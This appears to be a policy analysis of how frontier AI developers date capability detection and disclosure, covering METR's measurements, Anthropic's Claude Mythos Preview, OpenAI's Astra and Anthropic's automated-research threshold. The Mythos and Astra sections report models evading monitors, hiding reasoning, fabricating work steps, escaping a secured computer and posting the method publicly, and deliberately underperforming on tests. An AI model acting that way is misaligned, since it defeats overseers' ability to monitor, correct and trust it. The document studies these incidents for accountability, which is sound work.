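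Tests of AI research ability depend at least as much on judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations and had its staff assess them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar," but found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models may have crossed a threshold during that year, but it would be hard to defend a particular month.

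More evidence doesn't always settle the question. METR saw a good deal of confidential material for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but much of that material had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained significantly uncertain about it.

The date also depends heavily on whether the threshold refers to benchmarks or to real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google actually use AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half at the doubling rate in METR's trend. The gap in dates may be longer, because Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon was growing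 much more slowly than the extrapolation.

### Retesting an old checkpoint

A developer that keeps its checkpoints can narrow the range later. Suppose a developer saved a copy of its model every week from February 16 to March 16 but tested only the first and last. An investigator could run the same test on the copies in between and, if the results were clear, narrow the crossing date to a single week.

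Such retrospective testing can show what the model could do, but not what the staff knew, such as the fact that a researcher opened the results file on March 23. A new test can also be unfair if it uses methods that nobody had in March. Ideally, an investigator would test the old checkpoint once with the original setup, to see what a competent tester would have found then, and once with the best current methods.

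To rerun the original test, a developer would have to keep more than the model's weights, as METR's procedure illustrates. METR combines each model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its work, and adjusts the setup on a small set of practice tasks. It then runs every main task six times, for about 1,000 runs, with limits on time and generated text. Runs often have to be restarted, and several people review suspected cheating and change scores where necessary. The process takes at least one to two weeks, so a raw score may exist well before the official result.

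A developer would therefore need to preserve:

- the weights of each checkpoint, including any version with fewer restrictions that testers used
- the prompts, the scaffold and the tools, in the versions used at the time
- the tasks, the scoring code and the limits on each run
- complete logs of every run, including abandoned ones, with later changes to scores and the reasons for them

To date the detection, it would also need its access logs and staff messages.

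Old tasks matter because new ones may measure something slightly different. When METR (2026) updated its collection of tasks in January, it accepted a "slight change in the quantity being estimated" to get a better test. Logs are useful even without the model weights, because they let METR correct its statistical mistake and ErnestScribbler test other assumptions without rerunning any models. But without more data from METR, ErnestScribbler couldn't check whether stronger human experts had attempted the harder tasks, a possible source of bias.

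Keeping a model as evidence can conflict with safety. In the Carnegie Endowment's example of a commitment, the developer agrees not even to keep a dangerous model that it can't secure, but deleting the model would destroy the best evidence of when it became dangerous. Keeping only the logs and test materials would be safer, though no one could then check whether the original test had missed something.

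### The incentive to test late or weakly

If detecting a capability leads to expensive safeguards, a public report or a pause, a developer that expects to find it benefits from delaying the test. The developer can also test on schedule but weakly, by using few tasks, making little effort to elicit the capability, or testing a model that still refuses dangerous questions.

Whether a small test helps the developer depends on the policy's rule. If the rule applies only when the developer is confident that the model is above 50 percent, a small test makes it harder to trigger. The model has to solve 15 of 20 tasks (75 percent), but only 220 of 400 (55 percent). If the developer must instead rule out the capability, a small test makes the model harder to clear. The developer can clear a model that solves up to 45 percent of 400 tasks, but on a 40-task test the limit is 13 (about 33 percent). A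 "cannot rule out" rule therefore gives developers a reason to run larger tests. It doesn't correct for poor elicitation, which lowers the score and makes a model easier to clear under any rule.

Developers also have reasons to test early. The Frontier Model Forum points out that early results give them more time to plan safeguards, and a company may be legally responsible for what it should have known. Most leading developers keep their testing teams separate from the teams that build the models, and some also separate testers from the people who make the final decision, to shield testers from direct project pressure. Some write down their methods and scoring rules before a test, which makes them harder to change once the results are in. The Forum thinks this is sometimes undesirable because testers often discover flaws in an experiment only while running it.

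The standard way to limit the range of possible dates is to test on a fixed schedule, such as the three-month interval in Anthropic's first policy. An auditor can also notice a missed test. But a developer can meet the schedule with weak tests, and Anthropic found that frequent deadlines could hinder better elicitation. Testing unfinished models is also difficult. According to the Forum, results from one checkpoint don't yet reliably show what a later one can do, and some tests reveal little until the developer has fine-tuned the model.

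A fixed testing interval also gets less useful as progress speeds up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts the historical doubling time for METR's horizon at about 210 days, falling to around 135 days in 2025. At the historical pace, the horizon would grow by about 35 percent in three months. At a still faster pace of 3.6 months per doubling, it would grow by about 78 percent. A developer would then have to test roughly every seven weeks to keep growth between tests to about 35 percent, which is demanding when one evaluation can take two weeks.

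A developer can reduce the burden by running lightweight automated tests throughout training and starting a full assessment when scores rise by a preset amount. The Forum reports that many developers may set such triggers, and that some have begun to build dashboards that track the scores in real time. This would tie full assessments to the model's progress instead of the calendar, provided the lightweight tests detect the relevant capability.

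At the same doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, horizons grow by 21 percent in 30 days (2^(30/110)). Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours among public models, so a developer at that level that delayed a test by 30 days could expect the frontier to have reached about 33 hours by the time it ran the test. A longer horizon on software tasks doesn't necessarily mean an equal increase in danger, least of all for chemical weapons. The horizon of the best models would still have grown by about 36 percent in the 49 days between the invented developer's crossing date and its new safeguards.

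## Two timelines from 2026: Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's Astra

Anthropic published its risk analysis of Claude Mythos Preview 42 days after staff began using the model. OpenAI announced its conclusion about Astra within about a day of reaching it. Both models are unusually good at hacking. Both companies have published enough for outsiders to reconstruct much of what happened, but neither has said what day someone first saw the evidence that mattered.

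### Mythos Preview, February to April

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that early signs during training suggested Mythos Preview would be very capable. Anthropic gives no date for these signs. They worried the company enough that, for the first time, it held a model back from wide internal use for a 24-hour review. Previously, staff could start using a model as soon as routine tests during training suggested it was ready.

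This time a team from across the company ran about a dozen sets of tests in parallel. Research leaders reviewed the findings, and staff got access on February 24. The review must therefore have started by about February 23, and the signs that prompted it came earlier.

| Date | Event | Which of the five dates it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Before the review; no day given | Signs of very strong capabilities in training | Test and detection of general ability, undated |
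| About February 23–24 | 24-hour review | Possible detection of greater sabotage risk |
| February 24 | Internal use begins; version 3.0 of the policy takes effect | None |
| After internal use began; no day given | A few outside customers get access | None |
| After internal use began; no day given | Staff find serious incidents | Detection of further evidence, undated |
| April 2 | Version 3.1 of the policy takes effect | None |
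| April 7 | Announcement, system card and risk update | Disclosure; the determination is undated |

The crossing date is missing too. Anthropic could probably narrow it down, because it tests several saved versions of each model. But for its automated tests on biological and chemical weapons, it published the highest score any version reached. That is a cautious way to describe the danger, but readers can't tell when a version first reached that score.

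Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers by itself. This ability led Anthropic to restrict the model, but it did not start any deadline under Anthropic's policy, which has no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic notes that the policy did not require it to withhold the model from general release. The dispute over dates mostly concerns a different risk, sabotage by the model itself.

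Some of the evidence for that risk came from the 24-hour review. The early version was better than its predecessor at completing side tasks without a monitor noticing. It could also do more reasoning without writing it down, and it sometimes made up steps in its work. But the reviewers found no sign of coherent harmful goals, and the model refused to help steal its own weights even under pressure. They recommended going ahead.

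In the following weeks of internal use, Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents, which were more alarming than the earlier evidence. In one test, an early version was told to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. It gained broad internet access and emailed the researcher, who was in a park and not expecting the message. Then, without being asked, it posted details of its method on several obscure public websites.

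That email would date the detection of this incident to the minute. The web posts may also have dates, as might a file that an early version wrongly published on GitHub. Anthropic hasn't released any of these dates. But it changed the model's training several times with such behavior in mind, so staff must have understood some of the incidents well before April 7.

### Was the 30-day analysis late?

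The 30-day clause in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy covered internal models that could pose significant extra risks. Anthropic published its analysis of Mythos Preview on April 7, in the system card and the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). The company judged the overall risk from misalignment to be "very low, but higher than for previous models."

Critics argued afterward that this may have been too late. If Anthropic made its determination on February 24, the analysis was due by March 26 and came out 12 days late. But the clause counts from the determination, which Anthropic hasn't dated, so the critics worked backward from publication. Thirty days before April 7 is March 8. If Anthropic was bound by the clause and kept its promise, it can't have made the determination before March 8, by which time staff had been using the model for 12 days. (The critics counted the day of the determination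 as day one, which shifts these results by a day.)

The inference is sound but conditional. It doesn't show that Anthropic made the determination, let alone when, because the company may have concluded that the clause didn't cover Mythos Preview.

Whether the clause covered the model depends largely on the word "significant." Anthropic could argue that a risk it calls very low is not significant, even if it is higher than before. On a narrower reading, the clause covers only risks from a model that is near or past one of the policy's capability thresholds. The critics considered this reading but thought it would leave the clause with almost no effect.

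Anthropic wrote in the system card that the sabotage threat model applied to Mythos Preview, and that the model could "significantly affect our previous risk assessment." It then wrote a separate report on that risk alone. Since the clause requires only that a model *could* pose such risks, Mythos Preview probably fell within it.

This does not show that the analysis was late. Anthropic's best defense is its statement in the system card that it was "not aware of the level of risk" when it first deployed the early versions. The most worrying behavior emerged only in later use, so a determination in mid-March is quite plausible. But the February review had already found that the model was better at evading a monitor, and a stricter company might have decided then that the model *could* pose a greater risk. A dated list of the incidents would help a good deal, because waiting until March 8 would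 be harder to defend if the worst of them happened in the first week of internal use.

The April 2 revision, in which Anthropic switched the comparison to models in an earlier Risk Report, does little to help either side, because Mythos Preview faces nearly the same test under both versions. The strongest model in the February report was Claude Opus 4.6, which was also the natural comparison among the public models. One critic suggested that the new wording might have excluded Mythos Preview because there was no earlier report to compare it with, but the February report was an earlier report.

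The critics disagreed about how strong the 30-day complaint was. One thought it was unclear whether Anthropic had broken its promise, although the response this critic got from Claude Opus 4.6 was that there was a strong case that it had. The critic also objected that the determination had no deadline, and hoped Anthropic would have to make it before internal use begins, because a model used inside the company already has opportunities for sabotage. The critic doubted that the delay mattered much for safety, except as a sign that the company might struggle to follow its own checklist.

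Anthropic doesn't appear to have answered the complaint publicly. In May it revised its rules for such updates, but it didn't link the change to Mythos Preview.

### The argument about "public deployment"

A second complaint concerns Anthropic's separate duty to publish an analysis when it "publicly deploys" a significantly more capable model. This duty has no 30-day grace period and doesn't depend on a determination of greater risk.

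Anthropic cited this duty in the system card, which suggests it considered sharing Mythos Preview with selected organizations a public deployment. But a small group of outside customers already had access through a research program. The critics inferred from partners' testimonials in the April 7 announcement that some had been using the model for weeks. They argued that if giving it to a few dozen organizations in April was a public deployment, giving it to a smaller group in March probably was too, and the discussion was late. They considered this the stronger of their two complaints.

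One reply was that "public deployment" naturally means that members of the public can use the model, and they couldn't. On that view, Anthropic may have copied the system card passage from an earlier card, or drafted it while still planning a general release. Others said that Anthropic writes ambiguous commitments and shouldn't get the benefit of the weaker reading each time. They also pointed out that the policy covered internal use and public deployment but not limited outside release, an odd gap if outside access creates risk.

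Anthropic's wording supports both sides. In the system card, it describes the duty as applying when it "releases" a model and says it decided to "release" Mythos Preview to a small number of partners, but in a footnote it says the model "has not been released." The ordinary meaning of "public" favors Anthropic, but that reading makes it hard to explain why Anthropic cited the duty.

This dispute would be easier to settle than the first. The outside customers know when they got access, so Anthropic's records aren't the only source for the date. The remaining question is what a word means, and Anthropic could answer that in a sentence.

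### The coincidence on February 24

Staff got access to Mythos Preview on the day version 3.0 of the policy took effect. Anthropic's first Risk Report apparently came out the same day. Since version 3.0 replaced much of the earlier promise about safeguards, some readers wondered whether the company had changed the rules with this model in mind.

The order of events within the day could also matter. If staff got access in the morning and the report came out that afternoon, Mythos Preview might have belonged in it, provided Anthropic had already judged the model significantly riskier.

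There are innocent explanations. A rewrite on this scale presumably took months, and Anthropic may have wanted the new rules in place before it deployed a much stronger model. If the aim had been to keep Mythos Preview out of the report, waiting until February 25 would have been a much better way to do it. Still, Anthropic knew before February 24 that the model was likely to be very capable, because that was why it held the review. No public evidence shows whether the people finishing the policy knew this or whether it influenced them.

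Drafts of the policy, the board's approval record and the review's start time could answer that question. Version 3.0 also requires a later Risk Report to explain how Anthropic decided to deploy a significantly riskier model internally between reports, and whether the decision still looks reasonable. Like the 30-day clause, this requirement applies only if Anthropic has determined that the model was significantly riskier.

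### Astra, August and September

OpenAI was already slowing some research when it reached its conclusion about Astra. In July, other OpenAI models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and OpenAI had paused some training to improve its security. At the Black Hat security conference in the first week of August, Michael Dalton of OpenAI's technical staff said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security," according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

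OpenAI announced its findings about Astra on Friday, August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company reported that its latest tests "over the past few days" had shown significant advances. Based on those results and expert assessments, it had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. A model is at that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from only a general instruction.

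| Date | What happened | What OpenAI changed | Which of the five dates it supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week of August 3 | Black Hat remarks | Security upgrades and slower research, already under way | None |
| "Past few days" before August 7 | Strong test results | Nothing announced | Test and probably detection, no day given |
| August 6 or 7 | OpenAI cannot rule out Critical | Stricter controls on Astra follow | Precautionary determination |
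| August 7 | Public announcement | Pauses Astra work that falls short of the new controls; monitors its use as an agent | Disclosure |
| August 18 | Second post | Reports wider monitoring; largest planned training run still on hold | Gives August 7 as the determination date |
| August 28 | Large training run restarts | New security requirements now in place | None |
| September 1 | Firm Critical designation | Restricts the most advanced cyber uses | Disclosure; the day of the firm determination is missing |
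| September 3 | Release and system card | Adds monitoring of customers' use | Disclosure of more evidence |

The two August posts differ by a day on when OpenAI made the determination. "Last night" in the August 7 post means August 6, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the date as August 7. The meeting may have run past midnight, or the second post may have used the date of the announcement. The difference has no practical importance here, but it shows how easily a date can change when the only public record is a company's later description, even between descriptions only 11 days apart.

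The Black Hat remarks are weak evidence that OpenAI knew about Astra earlier in the week, because the Hugging Face incident is enough to explain the slowdown. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Axios' August 10 follow-up, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), described the Astra slowdown as possibly the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. An outsider can't easily separate the delay due to Astra's test results from the delay that was already under way.

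The controls were burdensome, which suggests that OpenAI took its conclusion seriously. By August 18 it required monitoring whenever Astra ran with access to tools, and estimated that such monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Staff had to pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. Many Astra tasks were still on hold until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems. These controls do not help date the first strong result, because a company could respond just as forcefully to evidence several weeks old.

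OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, went further and said that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI had restarted its large training run four days earlier, but the new requirements were already in place, so restarting before the announcement probably made little difference to safety. OpenAI doesn't say when its assessment changed from "cannot rule out" to "meets," so September 1 may be only the day it told the public. Fortune (2026) reported that a handful of partners would get the most advanced cyber capabilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the restrictions would also block some legitimate defensive work.

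### Which strong result came first?

OpenAI has published many details about its tests but few dates. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a public set of tasks in which a model must turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected the score was inflated because some of the flaws were in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then succeeded by recalling and exploiting a different one.

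OpenAI therefore built a second test, labeled "June–August 2026," from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. The label suggests that the test was finalized in August, which fits the company's account. But the doubtful ExploitBench score came first, and it is debatable whether someone who saw it in July and reasonably suspected contamination had "detected" the capability.

The same problem arises in the tests that OpenAI's experts supervised. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra worked for 29 hours before it broke through the defenses of a widely used browser. The experts later found that this copy lacked some of the protections in the official release. They asked Astra to adapt its attack, and it succeeded against the official release after another 12 hours. Those 41 hours would fit within "the past few days," but OpenAI gives only the durations and doesn't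 say whether the tests took place before August 7 or were part of the further evidence it gathered afterward.

OpenAI calls the August results its "latest" evaluations, which implies there were earlier ones. It hasn't said when those took place, which checkpoints it tested or how close the results came to the threshold. The earlier results could easily have been unremarkable, since a model can improve quickly during training.

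They could also have missed something. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to do badly on a test and hide that it was doing so, could usually evade a monitor that read its reasoning. The company concluded that it probably could not catch such behavior reliably. There is no evidence that Astra hid its hacking ability, but a weak early score would be less reliable evidence that it lacked that ability.

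Several outsiders hold records that could be used to check parts of this account. Irregular, a security company, tested Astra on 226 tasks involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous leading model. Irregular must know when it received Astra and when the first strong score came in, but its results don't fully confirm the Critical designation because it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The UK AI Security Institute also tested Astra before release, but the institute's results that OpenAI published concern how easily monitors can follow the model's reasoning.

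The maintainers of the affected products may have better evidence, because OpenAI reported the flaws Astra found to them and they normally record when such reports arrive. A report credited to Astra from mid-July would contradict OpenAI's account. A report from mid-August would be consistent with it but prove little, because staff could have known about the flaw for weeks before reporting it. Records from outside testers, and from the organizations that tested an early version of Mythos Preview, have the same limit. They can show that a capability existed by a certain day, but can't rule out that the developer saw it earlier.

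### What prompt publication leaves unverified

OpenAI looks better in this comparison. It announced a precautionary conclusion almost immediately, without waiting until a release required it, although its framework set no deadline in days. A reader of the August 7 post knew what OpenAI had concluded, roughly when, and what it was changing. Anthropic disclosed much more about how its model had misbehaved, but it has never said whether or when it made the determination that its deadline depended on.

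Each company has published a date that the other left out. Anthropic says when staff began using Mythos Preview, so critics could calculate that 42 days had passed. OpenAI gives a determination date for Astra but doesn't say when staff began using it. If they started in June, the new controls in August came after two months of use, but if they started in August, the delay was very short. Astra may have attracted less criticism over timing partly because outsiders had no starting date to count from.

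By publishing quickly, OpenAI closed the gap between determination and disclosure, which was already the part of the timeline that outsiders could see most clearly. The time between detection and determination is still unverified. If a researcher had seen the first convincing result on July 20 and the company had spent 18 days deciding what it meant, OpenAI could still have published the same conclusion on August 7, announced the same controls and truthfully written that it had reached its decision the night before. Only the post's phrase "over the past few days" counts against this, and outsiders have only OpenAI's word for it.

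## The date of Anthropic's automated-research threshold

Anthropic has published a determination for its automated-research threshold, whereas the record of Mythos Preview contains none. Based on its share filings, it made that decision between November 2 and November 10, 2026. It is much less clear when, or whether, the company's research had actually reached the required pace. METR thinks this may have happened by July 15. Anthropic based its decision on what it expects from future models, so the doubling of progress that the threshold describes may not have happened yet.

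### What counts as meeting the threshold

Anthropic's policy gives two ways to meet the threshold, as Zinner explains. One is to have a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic wrote in November that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem close to being able to do this.

The other is a doubling of the pace at which AI models improve, so that one year brings as much progress as two did before. Anthropic compares its pace with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it has recorded without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so a company that doubled its pace only by hiring people or buying chips would not qualify. Continuing the trend must also seem likely to accelerate progress further. The policy applies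 if Anthropic can "observe or expect" a doubling, so the doubling doesn't have to have happened yet.

Doubling progress is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Models improve through better algorithms and through more computing power. If the two have contributed equally and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the total to double. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labor and experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery follows

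$$\text{discovery} \propto \sqrt{\text{labor} \times \text{experiments}}$$

so tripling it with the same experiments takes nine times the labor. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts the necessary speedup in labor at four to nine times initially, and perhaps ten times by now because researchers have already made the easier discoveries.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff estimated their own speedup in October at about twelve times on average. They voted by emoji in informal Slack polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence. By Cotra's reasoning, researchers could have been working several times faster for months before the company's overall progress doubled, so their memories of speeding up can't show when the threshold was reached.

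Anthropic last changed the threshold's wording in version 3.4 of the policy, in force since July 8, after finding the threshold difficult to apply. The factor of two is older, since Anthropic had already said in the April system card for Mythos Preview that its overall speedup was well short of twofold. The current text explains how to judge a doubling. Anthropic's August Risk Report lists both the threshold and the rules on coverage dates among the parts of the policy changed since the previous report.

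The August report, which Anthropic published on August 14, the last day the 30-day limit allowed, described models as of July 15, one week after the new wording took effect. The people who reworded the threshold may therefore have seen some of the figures the company was about to judge against it. No public evidence shows that those figures influenced them. Using the fastest earlier pace as a baseline makes the threshold harder to meet, but counting expected progress makes it easier, so the current wording isn't uniformly lenient.

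### From "not yet" to a determination

| Date in 2026 | Event | What it adds to the timeline |
|---|---|---|
| July 8 | Version 3.4 takes effect | The current test |
| July 15 | Coverage date of the August report | A possible latest date for the crossing, on METR's view |
| August 14 | Anthropic publishes the report | Progress faster, but not yet doubled |
| August 12–October 29 | METR works with Anthropic's internal data | An outside record of what the company had |
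| October 26 | First share filing | A warning that Anthropic may notice acceleration late |
| November 2 | First amendment | "May imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 5 | METR publishes its review and assessment | A plausible crossing by July 15 |
| November 9 | Mythos 5.2 system card | This model does not meet the threshold |
| November 10 | Second amendment | Determination disclosed |

Anthropic's share filings supply the firmest dates because outsiders can confirm them without the company's internal records. Before selling shares to the public, an American company files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission and amends it as things change. According to their covers, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26 and *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on November 2. It filed the second amendment on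 November 10.

In October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In an amendment on November 2, it added that this had already occurred, a rare public acknowledgment by a developer that it had detected such an event late. The amendment also contained the new statement about the threshold. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), that statement was based on internal estimates and expectations for future models.

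In the November 2 text, Anthropic also still stated that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Eight days later, it removed that statement and disclosed its determination, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress." If the earlier statement was accurate when filed, Anthropic made the determination within those eight days. Companies can face liability for misleading statements in a prospectus, so the wording carries more weight than a blog post would.

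The disclosure was easy to miss. *Anthropic最新招股书改了10个地方，更像恐怖小说了* (梁, 2026), a Chinese comparison of the two amendments, lists ten notable changes but not the determination. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page by November 12. Investors and others who read the very long filing could have learned of the determination on November 10, but someone who followed only Anthropic's safety pages would not have.

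### What METR saw inside Anthropic

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's previous Risk Report, from February, and agreed with its conclusion about catastrophic risk but did not think the report supported it. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its staff and had counted one missing answer as negative. Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it, a possibility that the doubling test addresses.

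METR had much more evidence for the later work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equal to about two and a half full-time people, which held about fifteen interviews over eleven weeks. The team saw data on training, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. According to the METR statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), it also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts of a future model's scores on various metrics. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

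One useful date was the day a model became available to most Anthropic employees. Brinsa points out that an evaluator can use this date to place a model on the timeline even if the company never releases it. Anthropic can evidently supply such dates, at least for the models METR studied.

METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. METR compared the score's growth since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

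| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95 percent interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It excludes the choice of models and the assumptions about task difficulty, which can nearly erase the acceleration or raise it close to threefold. The lower figure for all developers could mean that Anthropic's earlier progress was understated, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. METR's overall judgment applies only to well-specified tasks, and the team was not unanimous.

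METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. Its subjective estimate was that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. One researcher described trying far more ideas now that each no longer took a day or two to implement, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

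Readers can't check much of this. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the forecasts. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other labs go faster. That is a reasonable concern if faster progress is the danger. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic. This makes METR's judgment more credible but doesn't replace the redacted evidence.

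### Had Anthropic crossed it by July 15?

In the public August report, Anthropic estimated its speedup at less than a factor of two. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) adds that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production systems. The private version was less certain. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic also wrote that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

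METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and thought that "roughly two" would have told readers more than less than two. The criticism is fair, because the gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any of these estimates, yet "not yet by a factor of 2" suggests that the acceleration was still some way below 2.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the July 15 models posed a low catastrophic risk but had plausibly already crossed what METR calls an early warning threshold. Both can be true because such a threshold is meant to take effect before the danger becomes severe. Most relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that the company had not yet crossed the threshold in July.

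Anthropic's threshold is met when the company observes or expects a doubling, but the policy doesn't specify how confident the company must be, so both sides can cite the private report. The report would probably have been enough to trigger a "cannot rule out" rule, but 1.97 falls just short under a best-estimate rule.

Cotra went further than her METR colleagues and thought the threshold had already been crossed. She was writing in a personal capacity on November 6 and had not seen the redacted evidence. Progress at Anthropic had been about twice as fast as before for a year, and METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI.

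METR's central figures don't quite establish this, because of the two baselines. The first is the pace the company would have now without AI. If the actual pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.18 times the old one (1 + 0.2 × 0.9). The actual pace is about 1.6 times that. The second baseline is the *fastest* sustained progress without much help from AI, whereas METR used the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. If the fastest stretch was 10 percent quicker than that period as a whole, 1.9 falls to about 1.7.

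These calculations are rough, and a pace at the upper end of METR's range would change the answer. At three times the old pace, the first calculation gives 2.1. Still, the calculations suggest that Anthropic had reason to hesitate over whether it had *observed* a doubling.

The better argument for an earlier date rests on the word "expect." In August, Anthropic had an estimate close to two and believed that its models were a key factor in the faster trends continuing through July. It might well have expected to pass two soon. Anthropic can reply that it thought its estimate was probably too high, and that expecting a little more progress isn't the same as expecting a doubling by the policy's definition. The forecasts would help settle this. METR saw forecasts for a future model no later than October 29, so at least some existed before the November 2 amendment. If the determination rested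 on those forecasts, Anthropic had the basis for it several days before the amendment, and possibly several weeks.

### Two statements a day apart

On November 9, Anthropic published the system card for Mythos 5.2 and wrote that it did not believe the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." The second amendment followed the next day. Both statements can be true, because Anthropic may expect later models to replace its researchers or double the pace of progress even if Mythos 5.2 has done neither.

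Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected strongly to the first statement and said readers were being "gaslit." METR had just estimated an acceleration of about 1.9 times, possibly as high as three, and Mowshowitz thought Anthropic should have treated the threshold as met. "Gaslit" is harsh, since Anthropic acknowledged its uncertainty and disclosed the wider determination a day later. METR also found that AI could not yet do much of the most important work in model training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life."

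Still, discussing the threshold model by model was somewhat misleading. The doubling test concerns progress across models, so a reader of the system card needed to know what Anthropic thought about the trend. Anthropic wrote only that it planned to publish more about acceleration soon. Drafting and approving a sentence like the one in the second amendment presumably takes more than a day, so some people at the company probably knew on November 9 that the determination was coming or had already been made. Anthropic could have mentioned this in one line of the system card.

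### Why a change of pace shows up late

Suppose an index of model ability normally rises by one point a month, and the pace doubles on January 1. At the end of January, the newest model is one point above the old trend. If each score is uncertain by three points either way, the difference is hard to detect before April. At the end of May the gap is five points, but a single breakthrough worth five points would have produced the same gap. It becomes fairly clear which of the two happened only by the end of October, when the doubled pace has put the newest model ten points above the old trend and the breakthrough would have left it five points above.

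Mowshowitz acknowledges that the scores of Anthropic's public models alone fit a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. Including the unreleased models made a lasting acceleration more plausible. Outsiders who could see only public releases therefore had to wait longer than Anthropic's staff to recognize the trend.

The published estimates also kept rising. In late September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more. A later card for its smaller Haiku model put it at about 1.7, and in November METR estimated 1.9 using data from more unreleased models. Much of the increase may reflect better evidence about acceleration that had begun a year earlier, rather than progress speeding up over those six weeks.

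An overall growth rate can rise even when no company is growing faster. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue. The combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, then at an annualized eightfold rate in 2026. But Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year, and its increasing share of the total pulled the overall rate up.

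Tests of individual models don't establish when the threshold was reached. An outside commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "low" with noticeably less confidence than before, because its best task-based tests had saturated. A saturated test can't show whether models are improving at the old pace or twice as fast.

Anthropic's use of expectations is therefore defensible, and probably safer than waiting, because acting on a forecast gives the company a chance to prepare. As the company told investors, much of the evidence comes from lagging indicators. By the time a year of benchmark scores confirms a doubling, the research that produced it is finished and the next models may already be in use.

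But a forecast makes the date harder to verify. An investigator can retest an old checkpoint to see what a model could do, but a threshold based on what a company expects is crossed when the people in charge come to expect it. To date that, an investigator would need the successive forecasts, with their dates, and some record of who found them convincing. Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when it expects it.

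### What the determination requires

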